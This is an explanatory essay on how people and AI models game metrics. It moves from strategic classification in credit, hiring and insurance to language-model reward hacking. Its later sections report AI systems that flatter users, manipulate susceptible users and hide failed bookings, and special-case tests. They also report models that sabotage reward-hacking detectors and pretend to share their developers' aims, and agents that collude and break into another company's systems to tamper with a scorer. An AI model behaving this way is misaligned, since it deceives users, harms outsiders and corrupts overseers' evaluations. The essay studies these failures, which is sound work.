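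Whether any grading scheme can make the student study depends on how long the student would need to gain the same points by cheating and copying. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework. Gaining those points without studying would take 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying homework, or 80 minutes in total, so the student would save no time. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the student could match it in 40 minutes and use the other 20 to raise both marks further. The teacher sees only the marks, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then make the student study.

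Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. If some mix of actions matches the desired action on every feature with less effort, no rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the desired action. If no such mix exists, some weighted sum of the features can induce it, so a more complicated formula is never needed. The right weights depend on how much effort people can make and how quickly its returns diminish, but whether such weights exist does not.

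In the credit example, phoning the card company to ask for a higher limit may raise unused credit as much as months of saving. If so, no rule based on unused credit alone would persuade people to save. The bank could also score total debt, which a higher limit doesn't reduce, but to measure it the bank would have to find out about payday loans.

The method assumes the evaluator knows every number in the graph. A teacher may have a rough idea of how much cheating helps, but a bank with hundreds of features probably doesn't know what affects each one.

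### Why past records may not be enough

Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that hires people partly for their open-source contributions, meaning code they publish for anyone to use. In the company's data, people who contribute more are better engineers. Contributing may make them better, or better engineers may contribute more. The data can fit both explanations, but rewarding contributions improves engineers only if the first is true.

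The paper proves a general result by means of a reduction, an argument that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Suppose the company had a program that took data on applicants and the cost of changing each feature. The program would return a rule that improves the average outcome, or report that no such rule exists. The company could use it to find the direction of an arrow as follows:

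1. Choose two variables with a direct causal link but an unknown direction, such as contributions and skill.
2. Tell the program that skill is the outcome, that applicants can change their contributions for free, and that changing anything else costs too much to be worthwhile.
3. If the program returns a rule, contributions affect skill. If it reports that no rule exists, skill affects contributions.

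Repeating this for every linked pair would give the direction of every arrow in the diagram. But observation alone generally can't determine all these directions. So no program that relies only on observational data can always find a rule that improves outcomes when one exists. (The proof assumes that if one variable affects another, some change to the first raises the average of the second. This fails if, say, contributing only makes a person's results more variable.)

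The same reasoning applies to finding conflicts before deployment. If past records show that raising a feature would damage the outcome, they also show that the feature affects the outcome. Past data can't always establish such causal links, but the path test for the recommender assumes they are already known.

Miller and colleagues' result rules out a method of designing good incentives that works for every dataset without further causal information. They don't conclude that good incentives are impossible to design, since a principal often has such information. A bank doesn't need an experiment to know that high interest makes a debt harder to repay. But it does have to anticipate that applicants might use payday loans to raise their scores, and past records may contain few of these loans if nobody had a reason to use them that way.

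### Learning from trial rules

A bank can also experiment with its rule. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) give a method for finding the rule that most improves outcomes. The bank first publishes a rule that ignores every feature and records the average outcome. It then tries one rule for each feature, rewarding only that feature, and measures how the average outcome changes. This change includes the effects of everything people do in response, even through variables the bank can't observe. In the final rule, each feature's weight is proportional to the change that rewarding it produced, and is negative if the outcome got worse. Ten features need eleven trials, which the bank can run at the same time on separate groups.

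Shavit and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. A unit of defensive driving and a motorcycle licence each add 1 to safety. People who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it, which adds 2 to safety. People who learn to ride a motorcycle get the licence but also become more reckless, which subtracts 2. Minivan drivers tend to be careful because many are parents, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone more careful.

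| Feature that the trial rewards | Change in safety |
|---|---|
| Owning a car | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 |
| Having a motorcycle licence | +1 − 2 = −1 |

An insurer that wants safer drivers should therefore give these features weights in the ratio 2 : 0 : −1. But an insurer that only wants accurate prices might prefer to use minivan ownership, which predicts careful driving as long as few people buy a minivan for the discount.

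Suppose car ownership varies between customers with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to how safe they were before the rule. Putting a weight of w on ownership raises average safety by 2w. But it also gives different predictions for equally safe customers whose ownership differed to begin with, which adds w² to the average squared error, even if the insurer adjusts everyone's price to get the average right. Predictions are therefore most accurate when the weight is zero, but safety keeps improving as the weight rises to whatever limit the insurer sets.

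Accuracy has two parts, which can also conflict. The insurer has to predict how safe customers already were, which favours any feature that correlated with safety in the old data. It also has to predict how much customers' responses change their safety, which favours features by how much changing them affects safety. The more customers respond, the more the second part matters.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) also uses the responses to successive rules, but to estimate how much each feature affects the outcome. In the insurance example, though, even the correct effects of the visible features would mislead an insurer that wanted safer drivers, because rewarding the licence makes people less safe even though its true effect is +1.

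Trials also have drawbacks. The insurer's predictions get worse while it experiments, and customers in the motorcycle trial become more dangerous drivers. Shavit and colleagues say that their method suits outcomes that arrive soon, such as short-term creditworthiness, better than long-term professional success. The method also requires new applicants for each trial. They assume that responses grow in proportion to the reward, which isn't always true. A trial with a low rat bounty could have missed breeding altogether if cages were worth buying only at a higher one.

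### Does using only causal features help?

Scoring people only on features that cause the outcome can fail, because an action that improves one of those features may damage another cause that nobody measures. The motorcycle licence is an example.

Rewarding a non-causal feature can still lead to real improvement. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which practice improves skill and skill improves a portfolio, but changing the portfolio doesn't affect skill. If an employer rewards only the portfolio, and practising makes a good portfolio easier to produce, applicants do more of both. For one set of effort requirements that fits the paper's formula, applicants raise the portfolio by 1 unit and practice by 0.5, so skill rises by 0.5. The result can reverse under the same causal diagram if only the effort required changes. When practising and polishing the portfolio get in each other's way,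 applicants may raise the portfolio by 1 and cut practice by 0.5, so skill falls by 0.5.

Under stricter assumptions, causal features do protect the principal. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan example in which income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because a person's background affects both. Suppose everyone with an income of at least $50,000 repays, nobody below $30,000 does, and in between it depends on background. The bank lends only to people with incomes of at least $50,000. If everyone between $30,000 and $50,000 is willing and able to raise their income by up to $20,000, they all reach $50,000 and repay. The bank then makes no errors, even if applicants become more determined, because anyone else who reaches $50,000 will also repay. If the bank rewarded education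 instead, more determined applicants would lead to more bad loans.

This requires the effect of background to disappear above some income, and applicants to be willing to make the effort. Góis and colleagues show that when background matters at every income, dropping education protects the bank from changes in how education relates to repayment, but also throws away useful information. They tested their results only on synthetic data. Their model also treats every change in income as real, whereas a bank sees recorded income, which an applicant can raise with a forged payslip.

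*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after people respond, which avoids sorting features into causal and non-causal ones. Suppose the best cut-off for honest applicants is a score of 50, and applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points. A bank that regarded all these changes as fake would raise the cut-off to 60. The paper proves that if the changes bring real improvement, the best cut-off lies between 50 and 60.

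For our credit-card applicant, though, this assumption would predict an 88 percent chance of repayment no matter how she reached a score of 60. That prediction is right only if she got there by spending less. The model also assumes that higher feature values never go with worse outcomes, so in the model no applicant's response can make them a worse borrower. The model can help a bank that has already ruled out harmful responses, but the bank can't use it to find them.

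*On the strength of Goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, argues that a learner that ignores the causal structure of its data ends up with a proxy that diverges from the goal. The paper distinguishes three structures: ordinary confounding, where a third variable affects two others, as background affects education and repayment; a new structure it calls "mirror confounding"; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. The argument gives principals a reason to learn the causal structure, but it doesn't imply that knowing the structure is enough. A bank that knew the causal structure perfectly could still lend to people whose scores were high by luck, or accept forged payslips.

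### Designing a metric that people will try to game

Manheim recommends several ways to make gaming harder. He supports them mostly with reasoning and examples rather than trials that compare them, but the models in this section allow some checks.

Pre-gaming takes the least effort of these methods, and it might have warned officials in Hanoi against paying for rat tails. It resembles the "pre-mortem" popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which planners imagine that a project has failed and look for reasons. Manheim cites research that supports this kind of planning but notes that people often do it badly. For the credit score, it might bring up payday loans, which the bank's records would not show. But designers can go too far in closing loopholes. If a school requires a set number of hours for each of a teacher's tasks, the teacher can no longer prioritise the most useful ones.

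Using several metrics helps if the desired action raises all of them but each has to be gamed separately, as in the classroom example. But if one kind of cheating added 3 points to both test and homework, forty minutes of it would replace an hour of studying, and no choice of weights would help. Manheim similarly warns that testing more subjects takes up more class time without stopping students from cheating. Extra metrics can also protect things that a score leaves out, since even a crude measure such as hours of art classes may stop a school from dropping them. But they add complexity, which makes it harder for people to see what they should do and for designers to see how people might cheat.

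Secrecy works best for a metric that the principal uses once, with people who understand the goal. Over time, people infer the rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy also favours insiders who know how the system works. Secrecy can also remove good incentives. Shavit and colleagues describe new drivers who take a driving course to get cheaper insurance and may become safer as a result. They would have less reason to take the course if they didn't know about the discount. Many real applicants know only part of the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to this situation.

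Randomisation keeps the possible metrics public but leaves the final choice to chance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the test or the homework counts. Ten hours of cheating on the test then earn 30 or 0, an average of 15, while studying always earns 20. For a student who cares only about the average, this is the same as giving both marks equal weight, so randomising helps only where equal weights would. Shavit and colleagues cite Braverman and Garg's argument that random rules can sometimes serve the decision-maker better than fixed ones. Manheim also notes that randomly giving different groups different weights lets the principal compare the results, much as in the insurer's trials. But people may find it unfair that chance affects their reward, and may make less effort.

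The principal can also wait until people have acted, then choose some of the weights or drop a metric they have gamed. If the teacher finds signs of cheating on the test and counts only the homework, a student who spent all ten hours cheating gets nothing. This keeps each measure simple, but people don't learn what counted until after they have acted, and whoever chooses the weights can favour friends or justify a decision already made. Manheim therefore suggests leaving only part of the metric undecided, explaining the process beforehand and giving the choice to someone without a direct stake in the result.

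## Language models rewarded for approval and for passing tests

Training makes a language model give more of the kinds of answer that score well, whatever earned the score. The effect is similar to loan applicants looking for the easiest way to raise their scores. Developers mostly use two kinds of metric. They reward approval, measured by people's ratings, for requests such as advice or summaries, and they reward passing a test for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

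For approval, developers usually rely on a reward model's predictions of people's ratings. In the standard version, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, people compare two answers and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust it until the scores fit people's choices under the formula

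chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A leads by one point, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that people prefer it, and if A leads by two, an 88 percent chance. The reward model learns which answer people picked, not which was correct, so it also rewards anything that led people to pick wrong answers.

### What raises a rating and what passes a test

| Metric | What raises it | Sign for the principal |
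|---|---|---|
| Rating | accuracy | wanted |
| Rating | clarity | wanted |
| Rating | length | neutral, unless it crowds out something useful |
| Rating | flattery | unwanted when it confirms a mistake or a bad plan |
| Rating | concealing an error | unwanted |
| Test | a correct solution | wanted |
| Test | a special-cased solution | useless, and harmful if someone relies on it |
| Test | interference with the scorer | unwanted |

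A special-cased solution works only on the test's own examples. If the test asks a program for the tenth and twentieth prime numbers, the program can just contain the numbers 29 and 71. A principal who knows this loses a little time, but if they trust the test, they may build other software on the program, which a failed test would have prevented. Concealed errors do damage in the same way. A traveller who is wrongly told that a booking succeeded won't know to try again until they reach the airport.

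Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of gaming to compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. They hypothesize that as models become more capable, they will move from exploiting surface features such as length and flattery to exploiting the scorer's blind spots, and eventually the tests and logs themselves. The experiments below include examples from both ends of this progression.

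### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers could optimize against a reward model before answers got worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies.

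They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fit

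best-of-n: gold reward = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (α − β log d)

The starting model has a gold reward of zero. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the proxy, and β was smaller for larger reward models.

The formulas also give the point past which the principal would have done better not to optimise. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. If the formulas hold that far out, further optimisation lowers the gold reward for a long stretch before the principal is worse off than at the start.

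Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held when they checked it on up to 60,000. Training reward models on more comparisons also improved the results, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. The larger language model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The experiment therefore gives no sign of the capability thresholds that Pan and colleagues found in traffic, although it compared only two model sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier.

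These curves show how one reward model fails to match another, which is not quite the problem developers face. The gold model was itself trained on human ratings. If the raters liked flattery, more flattering answers would raise the gold reward and appear on the curves as an improvement. The gold model's scores may also be wrong for the strange answers that appear late in optimisation, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In a post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI also sets aside the problem that human preferences can fail to capture what matters. It reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 before the true objective began to fall.

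The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites 2024 work that found the same pattern when developers trained a language model directly on people's preferences. Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. According to research cited in *RubricArmor* (2026), models learn to satisfy these criteria literally while the overall quality of their answers falls.

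### Training on users' thumbs

Companies can also ask a chatbot's users to rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is free and reflects what users like, but users can't always see what the chatbot did or how its advice will turn out.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on user feedback could teach a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it towards conversations that earned especially good feedback and away from those that earned especially bad feedback.

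| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | support for a harmful wish | to encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | not hearing that the booking had failed | to claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | trying it and having a good time | to leave out the risks |
| Political questions | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

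The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The advice setting has the same structure as the recommender's unwanted path, because the chatbot influences what the user does, and the user's experience then affects the rating.

At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for failed bookings, which users could not see, but much less so for personal problems, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the personal-problems experiment with a mixed population, in which as few as 2 percent of users were susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. In the main version, the background to each conversation described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the background did not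 call them gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 50 percent of susceptible users and 70 percent of other users, while encouragement gets one from 90 percent of susceptible users and 10 percent of the others.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up across all users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
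| Encourages only the susceptible 2 percent | 70.4% |

The majority protects the susceptible users only as long as the chatbot has to treat everyone alike. Once it can tell them apart, it can encourage the susceptible 2 percent without losing approval from the rest. The metric rises by less than one point, so a company that watched the average would notice nothing unusual, while the few affected users could come to serious harm.

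Two safeguards did less than the researchers had hoped. Mixing conventional safety data into the training, up to 75 percent of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to catch. Even where the screening removed most of the openly harmful conversations, the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

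Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change after the training. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the test scores of chatbots that were still harmful. When the researchers had one chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reader would seldom have found a statement that the aim was a better rating.

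No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call the set-up for risky advice unrealistic. They do not estimate how many real users would reward such behaviour, but their argument requires only a few such users and a model that can recognise them. The result also held for Gemma 2, another family of models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

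A few months later, user feedback contributed to a real failure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

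The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Suppose the total reward is the main reward plus w times the thumbs reward, and a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main reward but 3 points higher on the thumbs reward. The flattering answer then gets the higher total when w exceeds two thirds. If w starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.4, each change looks harmless when developers test it alone, but together they raise w to 0.8 and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI describes something similar, in which each change had looked beneficial individually. The extra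 metric weakened the reward instead of protecting it, because flattery scores well on thumbs ratings.

The checks before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the trial had the same flaw as the reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts. It has since said it will block releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good.

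This is a company's early account of its own mistake. It gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes. It does show that users can like a model in a trial and its developer can still regret the release within days.

### Legal answers without an answer

An experiment with legal questions shows how length can displace something useful. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but did not depend on whether the answer was right. They then gave the model 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems, and instructed it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

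| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a properly marked answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model did not obviously get worse at law. It stopped giving answers, and that accounts for the whole fall in accuracy. (The last accuracy figure rests on only about 35 answers, so it's weak evidence of preserved ability.)

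Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but they acknowledge that answers on the last line may simply have been cut off. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the reward for length kept rising past that limit. By the end of training, its replies filled the limit. A test with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations, but they have not run one. They also trained only one model, once. Either way, length did harm by taking up space that the answer needed, much as practice papers take up school hours.

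How much harm this did depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer is worth 1 and no answer is worth 0, the figures above imply these averages:

| Value of a wrong answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| −2 | −0.30 | about 0 |

Under the middle row's scoring, which Sahoo and Shenk use for their true reward, the loss is far smaller than the collapse in accuracy suggests. A client who would lose twice as much from wrong advice as they would gain from right advice is safer with the model that says almost nothing. This comparison leaves out the time people spend reading that model's answers and the risk that they trust its citations, which the researchers did not check against a database.

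Sahoo and Shenk also designed a warning score to detect answers that only look lawyerly. It rose close to its maximum and stayed there because it depended mostly on length, which the training was already increasing. They conclude that a check on gaming must not share features with the reward. OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update had the same weakness. The easiest remedies Sahoo and Shenk propose are to ask for the answer first and to stop rewarding length before the text reaches the limit.

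*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information, whose reward gave separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format. At one stage the reward was about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse, so a length limit doesn't explain every case. The paper attributes the problem to the structure of the reward, since the model could earn those points without answering correctly.

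### When cheating spreads beyond the test

In all these cases the model did badly on the kind of task it was trained for. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests could also change how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a model trained only on a large body of text documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to end the test program early with the signal that means success.

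The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on their tests of misalignment, meaning aims or conduct at odds with what its developers want, although nobody had trained it to behave this way. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

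The multitask model behind the rat bounty does not include such an effect. In that model, an activity helps or harms the goal only through its own results, so the most a principal can lose from a faked solution is the value of the task. But these programs were exercises that nobody needed, so the failed tasks did almost no harm in themselves. The harm comes from what the language model does later, on work that people do need. A developer who adds up the damage task by task during training would miss nearly all of it.

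When the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that in the text a model first learns from, people who cheat tend to do other bad things too, so training the model to cheat also makes it more likely to do those other things. Permission weakens this association because the same act no longer counts as cheating. The cheat, the reward and the useless program are the same with or without the added line, so a causal diagram of the test alone could not distinguish the two cases.

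Ordinary safety training worked less well. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned when carrying out multi-step tasks as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common interventions can hide misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

The researchers taught the model the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work, so the study shows that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Preventing the cheating also worked, but that requires developers to find the faults in their tests before the model exploits them.

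### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating also makes it hard to find out what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A 50 percent time horizon is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

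GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It sometimes exploited faults in the testing environment to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
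| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure counts some tasks as successes even though the model did not do them as instructed. The lowest may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. This is the loss of information that Strathern described, and here it affects a number that people use to judge how dangerous a model might be.

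METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR found it reassuring that people could see the cheating. If later models showed much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. That concern complicates a later comparison by the AI security company Gray Swan. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that across 25 scenarios, rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls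 their conclusions. The range suggests that current training doesn't inevitably produce heavy cheating. But a low rate can mean that a model cheats less or that it cheats in ways the scenarios don't catch, and the figures alone don't show which.

### Harm to people outside the arrangement

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had helped each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

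The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and passwords. The agents had already found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously used it, so they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate. Expecting this check seems to have pushed them from a useless shortcut towards a harmful one.

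The investigators inferred these motives from the agents' written reasoning. Williams and colleagues' experiments give reason not to take such text at face value, though an agent that openly discusses tricking a scorer is unlikely to be making excuses for itself. The investigation covered about 1,300 records from one week and did not examine how far the intrusion went.

Most formal models of proxy gaming count only the principal's goal, so they would leave out the losses of Hugging Face, which had no part in the arrangement between OpenAI and its agents. In Beale and colleagues' model of unethical strategies, for instance, the people a company harms matter only through the penalty they may later impose on it. Many models also begin with a fixed list of features or activities, but a test designer who had thought to list an attack on another company would probably have blocked it.

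The multitask model can include outsiders if we give each activity a third number, hᵢ, for what a unit of effort does to them. With reward p, the change in their welfare is

p × Σ hᵢ mᵢ / kᵢ

Suppose honest work has m = 1, g = 1, h = 0 and a cost of k = 4, and attacking an outsider has m = 1, g = 0, h = −3 and k = 2. Each unit of reward then adds 0.25 to the principal's goal and takes 1.5 from outsiders. Status-quo loss is negative, so the metric works by that measure, but the outsiders who are harmed had no say in its design.

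The same formula shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. The first agent to contact the others had decided that it could not solve its task legitimately. If honest work cannot succeed however hard the agent tries, the k for honest work is in effect infinite. The agent then puts no effort into it, and a higher reward only increases cheating.

After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It is trying to fix or remove training tasks that reward such behaviour, and its pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
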